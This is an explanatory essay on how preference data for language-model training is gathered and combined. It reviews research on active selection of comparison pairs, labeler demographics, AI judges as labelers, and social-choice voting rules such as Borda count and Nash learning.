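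Training then teaches the model what people agree on, so its average prediction for the 225 unfamiliar pairs still unlabeled rises to 90% and their entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the 25 labels on contested pairs came from a mixed group, they roughly cancel, and all copies put the other 75 contested pairs near 50%. The entropy of those pairs is still 1 bit, so they now rank highest for labeling. If the labelers were like-minded, all 25 labels favor the same side, the copies give that side 95% on the other 75 pairs, and entropy drops to 0.29 bits.

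| Rule | Contested pairs, round 1 | Round 2, mixed labelers | Round 2, like-minded labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Highest entropy | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Greatest removable uncertainty | 25 | 0 | 0 |

With mixed labelers, the share of contested pairs under entropy selection rises from 25% to 75%. The disputes haven't changed, but the model has learned the agreed pairs, so the contested ones are now the most uncertain. The removable-uncertainty rule drops the contested pairs because its copies of the model now all predict roughly even odds for them.

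The like-minded labelers arguably produce a worse result, even though neither uncertainty rule picks any contested pairs in round 2. The model now predicts one side's preference in all 100 disputes, based on 25 labels from that side, and is too confident for either rule to pick those pairs. Real models may end up in a similar position even with mixed labelers, since Zhang and colleagues found that training on every vote barely helped reward models tell contested pairs from agreed ones.

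Even in the column with 75 contested pairs, most of those pairs might have nothing to do with values. Suppose 5% of contested pairs are value disputes, as in the earlier invented pool. Over two rounds, entropy selection would then collect five labels on value disputes, while a random draw would collect one. Selection would find more value disputes, as assumed, but they would make up only 2.5% of the 200 labels.

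The example assumes each pair gets at most one label. If pairs can be selected again, entropy selection may keep returning to the contested ones. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this with tweets that people had labeled for moral content. Uncertainty selection kept requesting labels for tweets already in the training data, although more labels couldn't resolve the disagreement, and performance on individual labelers' judgments fell early in training. A similar pattern appeared in comments labeled for hate speech.

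This is the closest thing to a direct observation of the feared effect. But the labelers judged whether a tweet expresses a moral idea such as care or betrayal, not whether they share it, so two people with the same values could disagree because they read the tweet differently.

### Comparisons with random selection

Developers have little reason to use active selection if a random draw works as well. In Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, the largest-margin rule had an early advantage. After 256 labels on film reviews, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 82% of the time with this rule and 76% with random selection. After 768 labels, the figures were 90% and 88%.

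The advantage mostly disappeared in newer models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared Muldrew and colleagues' two-step rule with random selection on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters and used several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. Active selection showed no consistent advantage. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random selection gave higher win rates for all three language models, by 3 to 19 points.

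Each cycle of choosing pairs and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra computing might be worthwhile if it saved a doctor's time, but here it didn't reliably reduce the number of labels needed. Oh and colleagues suggest that current models have already learned so much before this stage that training on a random sample of their own answers is enough.

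The main exception was a small model, Gemma-2B, on harmlessness. With two of the judges, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 and 12 points, while active selection changed it by less than half a point. Each setting had only three runs, and random selection's average loss came from a few that failed badly. High win rates did not rule out such failures. In one run, all 16 sampled answers were empty after 500 training steps, yet the judge still preferred the model to its starting version more than 70% of the time.

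These results weaken the practical case for one rule, but they provide little evidence about whether selection finds disputes. Oh and colleagues call the rule "uncertainty-based", although its second step picks the pairs on which the model is most confident. They didn't test selecting near-ties or pairs with removable uncertainty, and they used no human labelers.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with crowd workers' choices in simulated robot control, though most of its experiments use an artificial judge that always prefers the movement with the higher true reward. In the test with crowd workers, no method predicted choices well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. The paper's own method assumes a single labeler, so disagreement between workers may partly explain these results, but the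 paper doesn't test that.

### Selecting for large differences in quality

Melikidze and colleagues found large gains from active selection by moving away from close comparisons. Their system collects answers from 30 language models to each prompt, estimates a range of plausible scores for every answer, and chooses two answers to compare. One rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest range of plausible probabilities that one answer beats the other. Their own DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the highest optimistic probability:

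highest plausible P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(highest plausible r(A) − lowest plausible r(B))))

Another proposed method, DRTS, draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and pairs the answers with the highest and lowest draws.

| Selection rule | Gain on four general benchmarks (points) | Gain on a reward-model benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
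| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |

Selecting comparisons for uncertainty alone trained a worse language model than selecting them at random. For reward models, its lead over random selection was within the margin that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. They think large differences in quality give a clearer signal than comparisons between two similarly strong answers. With DeltaUCB or DRTS, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones.

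If developers follow these results, active selection may send labelers fewer contested pairs than a random draw would, because people tend to agree when one answer is good and the other is bad. But a large predicted difference doesn't guarantee agreement. On the pet question, the system could score the refusal high and the list low, or the reverse, and pick the pair because the scores are far apart.

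The design also limits how far any of these rules could concentrate disputes. Each prompt gets one comparison, and the rule changes only which two answers are compared, so prompts about moral questions are as common in the result as in the original pool. An AI judge supplied the labels by scoring truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, so the experiment can't show how often people would have disagreed.

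### The prompts predicted to be most divisive

The best evidence that selection could concentrate value disputes comes from a method for cleaning up a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove divisive prompts from WildBench, which uses real user requests to compare language models. They took answers from the five highest-ranked models and used the classifier they had trained on HelpSteer2 to predict how labelers would score each answer. An answer's divisiveness was

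P(score of 1) × P(score of 5)

and a prompt's divisiveness was the average over its five answers. They then read the 50 highest-ranked prompts. In 21 of them (42%), the answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, compared with 5% of the contested pairs they had read in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2. Another eight (16%) had unclear prompts, slightly less than in the two datasets.

A difference this large is unlikely to come from sampling error, since 21 out of 50 is compatible with a true share of about 29% to 56%. It is still only suggestive. The prompts differ from those in the training datasets, nobody collected new votes on them, and there are further reasons for caution:

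- Answers from five models offer more chances for one to refuse than a single pair does.
- The formula favors extreme scores. If half of labelers would give an answer a 2 and the other half a 4, its divisiveness is zero. Disputes over length may often look like that, while a refusal could easily receive both a 1 and a 5.
- A model may refuse because a task seems impossible, so not every choice between complying and refusing involves values.

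Most importantly, the method searches for human disagreement, while active selection usually searches for small score gaps or removable uncertainty. A pair can have a high chance of receiving both a 1 and a 5 without having either. The result suggests that a developer could find a concentrated set of possible value disputes by looking for them, but it doesn't show that a developer who is only trying to save on labels would find them by accident.

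In all 21 of these cases, WildBench's AI judge preferred the answer that complied. If a judge like this labeled such prompts for training, its labels would all favor compliance. As with the like-minded labelers, no opposing labels would cancel them out, and the model would have no sign of a dispute.

### Selection methods built for disagreement

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, argue that the usual active learning methods assume that every item has one true label, that the labeler reports it without error, and that all items cost the same to label. If people can reasonably disagree about an item, the model's high entropy may correctly describe the item rather than reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. Gruber and colleagues recommend training on the distribution of labels, allowing several labels per item, and choosing the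 labeler as well as the item. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

One rule they describe, from Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), first trains a separate model to predict how much people will disagree. It then picks the items where this predicted human entropy differs most from the main model's entropy. In the pool of 1,000 pairs, a perfect predictor would give these results:

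| Pair | Human entropy | Model entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, people agree | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contested, model predicts 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contested, model predicts 95% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The rule stops selecting a disputed pair once the model correctly predicts the disagreement, and it returns to disputed pairs that the model has wrongly treated as settled. Entropy selection does the reverse. But the rule depends on predicting disagreement, and the best detector that Zhang and colleagues tested on preference pairs was weak. With a similarly weak detector, the rule would select many pairs by mistake.

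In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) give a single model a separate output for each labeler. They can then measure uncertainty for one person or for the group, by combining the outputs and calculating

H(group) = −Σ p × log p

where p is the combined probability of each label. On two collections of posts labeled for hate speech, the approach came close to the results of full training with about 30% of the labels. It also matched human disagreement much better than a model with one output. On the smaller collection, though, selecting by group entropy was slightly worse at this than selecting at random.

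Separate outputs for each labeler could also help distinguish firm disagreement from wavering. If three labelers firmly say yes and three firmly say no, the group's entropy is high but each person's is low, whereas both are high if all six waver. Subtracting the average individual entropy from the group's would therefore indicate firm disagreement between labelers, much as removable uncertainty indicates disagreement between copies of a model. Wang and Plank tested adding the two entropies but not subtracting them. Their approach also requires knowing who gave each label and keeping the same labelers long enough for the model to learn their habits.

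Van der Meer and colleagues choose a labeler for each item after choosing the item. One strategy picks the person who has most often given the rarest label so far, and another picks the person whose labeling differs most from everyone else's. On the DICES chatbot conversations, their approach needed up to 38% fewer labels than training on all of them, with similar or better results. Most of the reduction came from collecting one label at a time, since choosing the labeler at random cut the number of labels by 37%.

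Selecting labelers for dissent can also exaggerate how much disagreement there is. Late in training on DICES, the collected labels showed about the right amount of disagreement on 64% of conversations when the labeler was chosen at random, but on only 17% when the rule chose the person who differed most from the others. Such a rule may help find minority views, but a developer shouldn't use its labels to estimate how common those views are.

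### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have measured what share of actively selected preference pairs are value disputes. The main experiments on language models used AI judges, which can't show how people would have split. Studies of human disagreement mostly concern hate speech, safety ratings or moral content, where labelers classify one text at a time.

Part of the measurement would need no new labels. A developer could hide the four votes on each MultiPref pair, let several rules pick pairs, and then compare how often people had disagreed on those pairs and on a random sample. Finding out which disagreements concern values would require labelers to judge the pairs again, with a clearer question and shared facts. If value disputes made up 5% of random pairs and 10% of selected pairs, the developer would need to examine about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

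## How far the choice of labelers changes the result

Any contested pair in the training data is labeled with somebody's preference. According to the fourth claim in the worry, the choice of labeler then decides what the system learns. This can happen by chance, when other people from the same population would have voted differently, or through recruitment, when a developer hires mostly people who lean one way.

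### The luck of the draw

Suppose a share p of the population prefers A. If a developer draws three labelers at random and takes the majority vote, B wins when at least two of them prefer it, which has probability

3p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)³

The table gives the chance that the less popular answer wins, for panels of three sizes.

| Population split | 3 labelers | 5 labelers | 101 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
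| 52–48 | 47% | 46% | 34% |
| 60–40 | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| 70–30 | 22% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 90–10 | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |

When the population splits 52–48 on a pair, the majority vote of three labelers is little better than a coin toss. Finding the true majority 97.5% of the time would take about 2,400 labelers, or $1,200 per pair at 50 cents a label. That would rarely be worth the money, because the wrong verdict disappoints only 4% more of the population than the right one. At 70–30, it disappoints 40% more. If each mistake is weighted by its probability, panels of three disappoint the most extra people when the split is around 70–30, which is hardly close.

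Chance also complicates any study that swaps labelers and counts how many verdicts change, as Ghafouri and colleagues did when they removed inconsistent labelers. If 60% of a population prefers one response and 40% prefers the other, the majority verdicts of two random panels of three will differ 46% of the time.

A reward model learns from many similar pairs, so an unrepresentative set of labelers on one pair matters less. But for a developer who wants to represent a population, the number of people matters more than the number of labels. Suppose 60% of the population prefers refusals on questions about animals. If 1,000 different people judge one question each, between 57% and 63% of the labels will usually favor refusing. If 20 people with firm views judge 50 questions each, the figure could easily fall anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

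### What recruitment can change

Recruitment matters only if groups differ. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer the refusal in the pet pair, so that a balanced population splits evenly. A workforce that is 80% male would give the refusal

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 47%

of the votes. A developer who trains on every vote gets data that is off by three points. One who takes the majority vote of a very large panel gets the male verdict nearly every time. Small differences between groups can therefore decide the label on a close pair, though they hardly affect the label on a lopsided one.

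In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured such differences and then trained models on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering. For some answers, the researchers had told the model to respond as someone who believes in patriarchy. The study was therefore more likely to find a gap between men and women than one of ordinary requests.

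The gap between men and women was modest. The paper reports that men rated answers "18% less toxic", but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. By the same conversion, if half of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants in Germany and the United States on any of the five qualities. Ali and colleagues made 70 such comparisons and found seven significant effects, while chance alone would produce three or four. Three of the seven remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

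They then used DPO to train seven models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on women's toxicity ratings and, separately, on an equal number of men's. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored their answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on average than those trained on men's. In similar comparisons, the share of emotionally aware answers was 4.9 percentage points higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and 4.6 points higher with feedback from White participants than from Black participants.

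Other experiments in the paper changed the method and left the mix of labelers alone.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's feedback instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of another training method, GRPO | 0.139 |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

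Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, so the gender difference of 0.035 is about a seventh of that. Few users would notice a difference that small in a single answer, though it might matter across millions of conversations. Every technical choice in the table had a larger effect than replacing all the men with women, and most recruitment would change the mix of labelers less than that.

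Some of the technical effects have simple explanations. Keeping only unanimous ratings leaves much less data to train on, and the two-point scale dropped all neutral ratings. The majority vote was also partly random, because each answer had about three ratings on a five-point scale, often with no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. It did about as well as one rating picked for each answer (reductions of 0.158 and 0.146). Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, so throwing away information probably explains more of the gap than silencing a minority does.

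The effects of group feedback are also less certain than they look. All seven models learned from the same women and the same men, so their agreement is weak evidence that other women and men would produce the same gap. Comparing models trained on two random halves of the participants would show how large a gap can arise by chance, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Labelers also disagreed substantially within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for toxicity among both women and men.

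Black participants found the original answers more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower emotional awareness scores to the models trained on Black participants' ratings. Black participants may have rated more generously, which would give the training less to correct. But GPT-4o-mini's scores might also match White participants' judgments of emotional awareness more closely. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against two experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, which doesn't rule out this second explanation.

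### Choosing a jury

In an earlier experiment, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (*Jury Learning*, 2022) let people choose whose judgments should count. They trained a model on online comments that thousands of people had rated for toxicity, so that it could predict how each of those people would rate a new comment. A user describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, and the software draws 100 juries that fit the description. It predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

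Moderators of online communities designed 16 usable juries, in which the share of non-White members was on average 2.9 times that in the original data. On 13.6% of comments, the juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier trained on combined labels. Two random labelers disagreed on those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

Chance explains little of this, because the median of 100 juries is fairly stable. But Gordon and colleagues changed the model as well as the jury. Their model predicted the average rating of ten real labelers better than the standard classifier did, even when the ten came from the original mix (an average error of 0.27 points instead of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 4). A jury with the original mix would therefore have changed some verdicts too. The 13.6% combines the effects of the new model and the new jury, and comparing the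 moderators' juries with a jury of the original mix under the new model would separate them.

The experiment gives clearer evidence that a single verdict fits some groups worse than others. The standard classifier missed the ratings of individual Black labelers by 1.12 points on average and those of Asian labelers by 0.83. The jury model's average errors were 0.65 and 0.62, respectively.

### Do traits predict individual labels?

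Most of the jury model's advantage came from modeling each labeler individually. The average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.90 with the standard classifier, 0.81 with a model given only the labeler's traits, such as gender and race, and 0.61 with the full jury model. Traits therefore account for at most about a third of the improvement.

Later work suggests that even this may be an overestimate. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 5,002 labelers from the same toxicity data. Their basic model had a separate output for each person. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation and, as a control, components shared by people grouped at random. Models with the real groups predicted no better than models with the random ones. For women, the F1 score, which balances missed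 cases against false alarms, was 62.2 without gender, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with shuffled groups. The title refers to the mistake of inferring what one person will do from the average of their group.

A model that already has a person's past labels may gain little from their traits, so new labelers are a better test of whether traits help. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 2,614 labelers across five tasks, one of which used the DICES chatbot conversations. For labelers in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, but adding an identifying number improved them much more. For new labelers, traits added almost nothing. The small gain for familiar labelers came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits. The model had apparently used the combination to identify individuals, without learning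 how people with those traits tend to judge.

Two papers from 2026 are more favorable to using labelers' traits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) combined at least seven traits per labeler, including political ideology. Its best model reached an F1 of 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on the toxicity data, while a model with a separate output for each labeler reached 0.608 and 0.543. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the 2023 study found no benefit from traits because each labeler had given too few labels to train a separate output.

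That criticism seems fair, but their own result may also depend on identifying individual labelers. The hate speech data had 2,316 labelers, of whom 2,315 appeared in the training set and 2,263 in the test set, so at most one test labeler was new. With seven or more traits, many labelers would have a unique combination that could identify them. In the toxicity data, up to a third of the test labelers were new, but the paper gives no separate results for them. It also includes no model trained on individual labels without labeler information, which would be the most direct comparison.

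In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) avoided this problem on a hate speech dataset by testing on new comments and new labelers, with shuffled demographic traits as a control. When people had mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments, traits raised AUROC from 0.647 to 0.660, while shuffled traits gave 0.645. The gain required a method that treats traits as a separate correction to the prediction from the text. In the other three combinations of data and method, the gain was 0.002 or less. Traits helped most on comments that divided people, which are the ones that matter here, but still left most of the disagreement unexplained.

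Wider profiles don't clearly do better. In *PluriHarms*, 13 demographic and psychological characteristics explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. That figure is low partly because most of the variance was between prompts, which a labeler's characteristics can't explain. *P1SCO* (2026) found only weak correlations between personality and the labels people assigned. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between two actions in a range of scenarios, and their overall tendencies were similar across demographic groups.

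The fourth claim can still be true when individual choices are hard to predict. In the pet example, knowing a labeler's gender raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50% to 55%, a gain too small for many experiments to detect. Yet a very large panel of women and a very large panel of men would almost always reach opposite verdicts.

The findings count against relying on demographic quotas. If most disagreement is within groups, a small panel with the right number of women and men can still have an unrepresentative mix of opinions. Developers who care about values could ask labelers about them directly. *ExpertIVS* (2026) simulated people's answers to the World Values Survey from written descriptions of their values. Removing their demographic traits lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. The test is partly circular, since the survey asks about the same values, but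 it suggests that traits add little once someone's values are known. For example, before hiring labelers to judge answers on dog training, a developer could ask them a few questions about animals and compare their replies with a representative survey.

### The AI judge as a labeler

An AI judge that labels a whole dataset is in effect a single labeler. Running it repeatedly only gives developers a better estimate of what that judge prefers.

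The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner about as often on contested pairs as on agreed ones, and it had a consistent lean toward compliance. On contested pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%, with ties making up nearly all the rest. If people had split evenly on these pairs, a dataset labeled by the judge would show 79% support for complying once ties were removed, a much larger distortion than the five-point gap between women and men in the example from Ali and colleagues' survey. The human votes may not have been even, though, so part of the lean could reflect what most labelers wanted.

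The judge also preferred some kinds of refusal to others. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with refusals that didn't, while those that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71%. Refusals that criticized the user's request or morals won 65%. A developer who trained on these labels could unintentionally produce a system that lectures people.

On a separate set of unclear prompts, the judge also gave higher scores to answers that covered several readings (an average of 8.48 out of 10) than to answers that asked the user what they meant (6.94). Such a judge would probably penalize a system that responded to the database prompt by asking whether the user wanted a simulation or a description.

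These results come from a 2025 paper, and newer judges may have different preferences, perhaps favoring refusals. Developers can check a judge before using it by running it on MultiPref pairs where the four labelers split two against two and one of the answers is a refusal. An unbiased judge would declare many ties and otherwise pick each side about equally often. If the judge favors one side, replacing it with one that favors the other would change the labels on a whole category of prompts at once, which ordinary turnover among human labelers is unlikely to do.

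## How voting rules turn split labels into one ranking

Even with a perfectly representative group of labelers, a developer must choose how to combine their votes. When there are only two answers, most rules pick the one with more votes. But a chatbot can answer a prompt in many ways, and with three or more answers, different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares these rules. Developers who train on pooled comparisons already use one, even if they never chose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

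### Standard training is a Borda count

Standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. With comparison data, an answer's Borda count is the chance that a random labeler prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on mixed preferences gives answer A a higher score than answer B exactly when A has the higher Borda count.

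The reason is that opposed labels cancel across all of an answer's comparisons together. Training settles when, for each answer A,

average predicted chance that A wins = average actual chance that A wins

where both averages run over the answers A could face. The right side is A's Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, finish the proof in a few lines. Imagine an answer with score t facing every answer in the set. Its predicted win rate rises steadily with t, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

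The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models don't meet the last condition. They compute every score from the same parameters, so improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even when every labeler prefers the first.

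### Five people and three colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how this rule can overrule a majority. Five people rank three colors by preference. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. All five prefer red to green, and three of the five prefer blue to both red and green.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
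|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (votes won) | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Majority contests won | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share in the maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Red wins the Borda count even though a majority ranks blue first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores red about 0.3 points above blue, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

The pet question could produce the same votes. Blue is the list of ways to discipline a pet, red is a refusal that explains how to train with rewards, and green is a curt refusal. Two people object to hitting animals and like the list least. Three want the list but prefer the helpful refusal to the curt one. Standard training then favors the helpful refusal. Without the curt refusal, the list would have won by three votes to two.

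Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which changes the voting rule. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the answers are then ranked by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts blue first. But when a population splits 60–40, a small panel often votes against the majority. If each comparison goes to three people from a large population that splits like these five, red still wins overall because it never loses to green. With panels of five, blue beats red 68% of the time instead of 65%, which is just enough for blue to win overall. Adding two labelers per pair, which a developer may expect only to reduce noise, therefore changes which answer comes first.

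Active selection can also reverse the result. If an algorithm skips the red–green pair because everyone agrees on it, only blue's two 60–40 wins remain in the data, and blue gets the highest score even though the labelers and their preferences are the same.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red. When they removed green from the options, it almost always answered blue. The experiment confirms the theory, but it used only one-word answers to a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in ordinary training.

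Choosing red isn't obviously a mistake, though, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers and puts polarizing ones lower, which is attractive if the aim is to avoid answers that some people can't stand. Critics reply that it rewards bland answers.

A more serious objection is that the result of a Borda count depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and a Borda count treats each as another opponent. An answer that beats curt refusals gets more credit if the sample contains ten of them than if it contains one. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone still has to define when two answers count as similar.

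### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it. If a randomly chosen person compares an answer drawn from it with one drawn from any other lottery, they are at least as likely to prefer the maximal lottery's answer as the other one. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the maximal lottery always picks that answer.

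Mixing matters when majorities form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three colors red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives each color a third of the probability. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, RLHF settled on green with near certainty, although nothing in the votes favored it. A method that approximates the lottery chose each color about a third of the time.

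Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole systems. It first trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, without scoring either answer on its own. It then trains the language model toward an equilibrium in which no rival would win more than half of the comparisons against it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a text summarization experiment in which a model trained this way won 59.8% of comparisons with the same model trained by RLHF. The test somewhat favors Nash learning, which trains models to win such comparisons. A practical drawback, according to the same review, is that training has to solve a game between two opponents instead of maximizing a single objective.

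The lottery respects majorities and ignores exact copies of an answer, though near-copies can still affect it. Its main weakness is that it can ignore the minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, both Nash learning and RLHF without a drift penalty always give that answer. If a few people change their minds, the system switches entirely to the other. When there is no majority favorite, the equilibrium has to be random, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so two users with the same question may get different answers.

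### What it costs to ignore strength of preference

None of these rules accounts for how much people care, because the votes don't record it. In the color example, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. Red's total value is higher than blue's if the three blue supporters value red at 0.9, and lower if they value it at 0.1, even though the rankings are the same in both cases.

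Siththaranjan and colleagues give a higher-stakes example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose one point from the extra text and 20% gain 50 points, including the information produces an average gain of 9.2 points per person but loses the vote 80 to 20.

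*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the problem can arise even when people don't disagree. In its example, a model can't tell three kinds of question apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. To illustrate with numbers that fit the example, suppose strategy A scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, B scores 0, 0 and 1, and C scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. C has the highest total, 2.6, but A wins the Borda count because it comes first on two questions, while C comes second on all three.

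How bad can this get? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

Distortion is calculated for the worst case over all possible populations, so a distortion of 2 means that a method may deliver only half of the utility that was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Each person chooses between two answers according to a Bradley–Terry formula based on their own utilities, with the utility gap multiplied by a number η (eta). The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. At an η of 4.6, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

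The results apply with unlimited comparisons. They depend on whether the method limits how far the language model may drift from its starting point.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η for large η, at most on the order of η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without bound if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently |
| Nash learning | (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η) | The same |
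| Best possible with one comparison per person | The same as Nash learning | The same as Nash learning |

At an η of 4.6, Nash learning has a distortion of about 2.34, so it always achieves at least about 43% of the best average utility. Without a limit on drift, RLHF's worst-case distortion is between 2.34 and 5.5.

Even the best method loses information because choices understate strong preferences. Suppose 19% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. People in the first group choose A over another answer 99% of the time, and people in the second group do so 39% of the time. The first group's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split. As a result, A gets almost exactly half the votes, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of each other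 answer is about 0.08. If the other answers also tie with one another, the votes don't distinguish A from the rest.

RLHF does worse under a limit on drift from the starting model because its scores can depend on comparisons with answers that the limit rules out. For example, most comparisons might involve a popular answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The limit prevents training from making C common, so the real choice is between A and B, but their scores depend mostly on how often they beat C. If a tiny minority loves B, B may beat C slightly more often than A does and get the higher score, even though A is far better for people on average. Nash learning avoids this by comparing answers only with rivals that the limit allows.

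These figures are worst cases from contrived populations. The exponential result also requires labelers to compare answers that differ greatly from those the starting model would give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF performs when the two sets of answers match. A developer who uses an algorithm to choose pairs may be moving away from this safer case.

### Rules that protect minorities

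Average utility can be high even when a small group gets very poor results. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a separate reward model for each group and then maximizing the average score of whichever group does worst, minus the usual drift penalty.

In the color example, suppose the two red supporters value red at 1 and blue at 0, while the three blue supporters value blue at 1 and red at 0.5. If we ignore the drift penalty, the rule gives red two-thirds of the time and blue one-third, so both groups get an average value of 0.67. The result would be the same with two red supporters and three million blue supporters, because group size doesn't matter. The rule therefore protects people like the low-income students, but it gives the same protection to any small group with unusual demands.

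The rule also needs to compare scores between groups, but people's choices don't show how one group's scores compare with another's. Adding one point to all of the larger group's scores would fit its choices equally well, but the red supporters would then always look worse off, and the system would answer red every time. The developer has to set the scale some other way, and that decides who counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

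*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this rule as one extreme of a family of rules. A developer can maximize average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Choosing the limit is also a moral decision, but the developer at least has to state it.

Another approach gives each view a share of the answers. The simplest version, called random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives the answer they like best. With the five people, it gives red 40% of the time and blue 60%. Kim and colleagues show that we can't tell from pooled comparisons how many people rank each answer first, so they use an upper limit instead. An answer's limit is its lowest vote share against any rival, because everyone who ranks it first votes for it in every comparison. In this example, the limits match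 the true shares of 40% for red, 60% for blue and 0% for green. In other cases the limits can add up to more than 100%, so the method divides each by their total.

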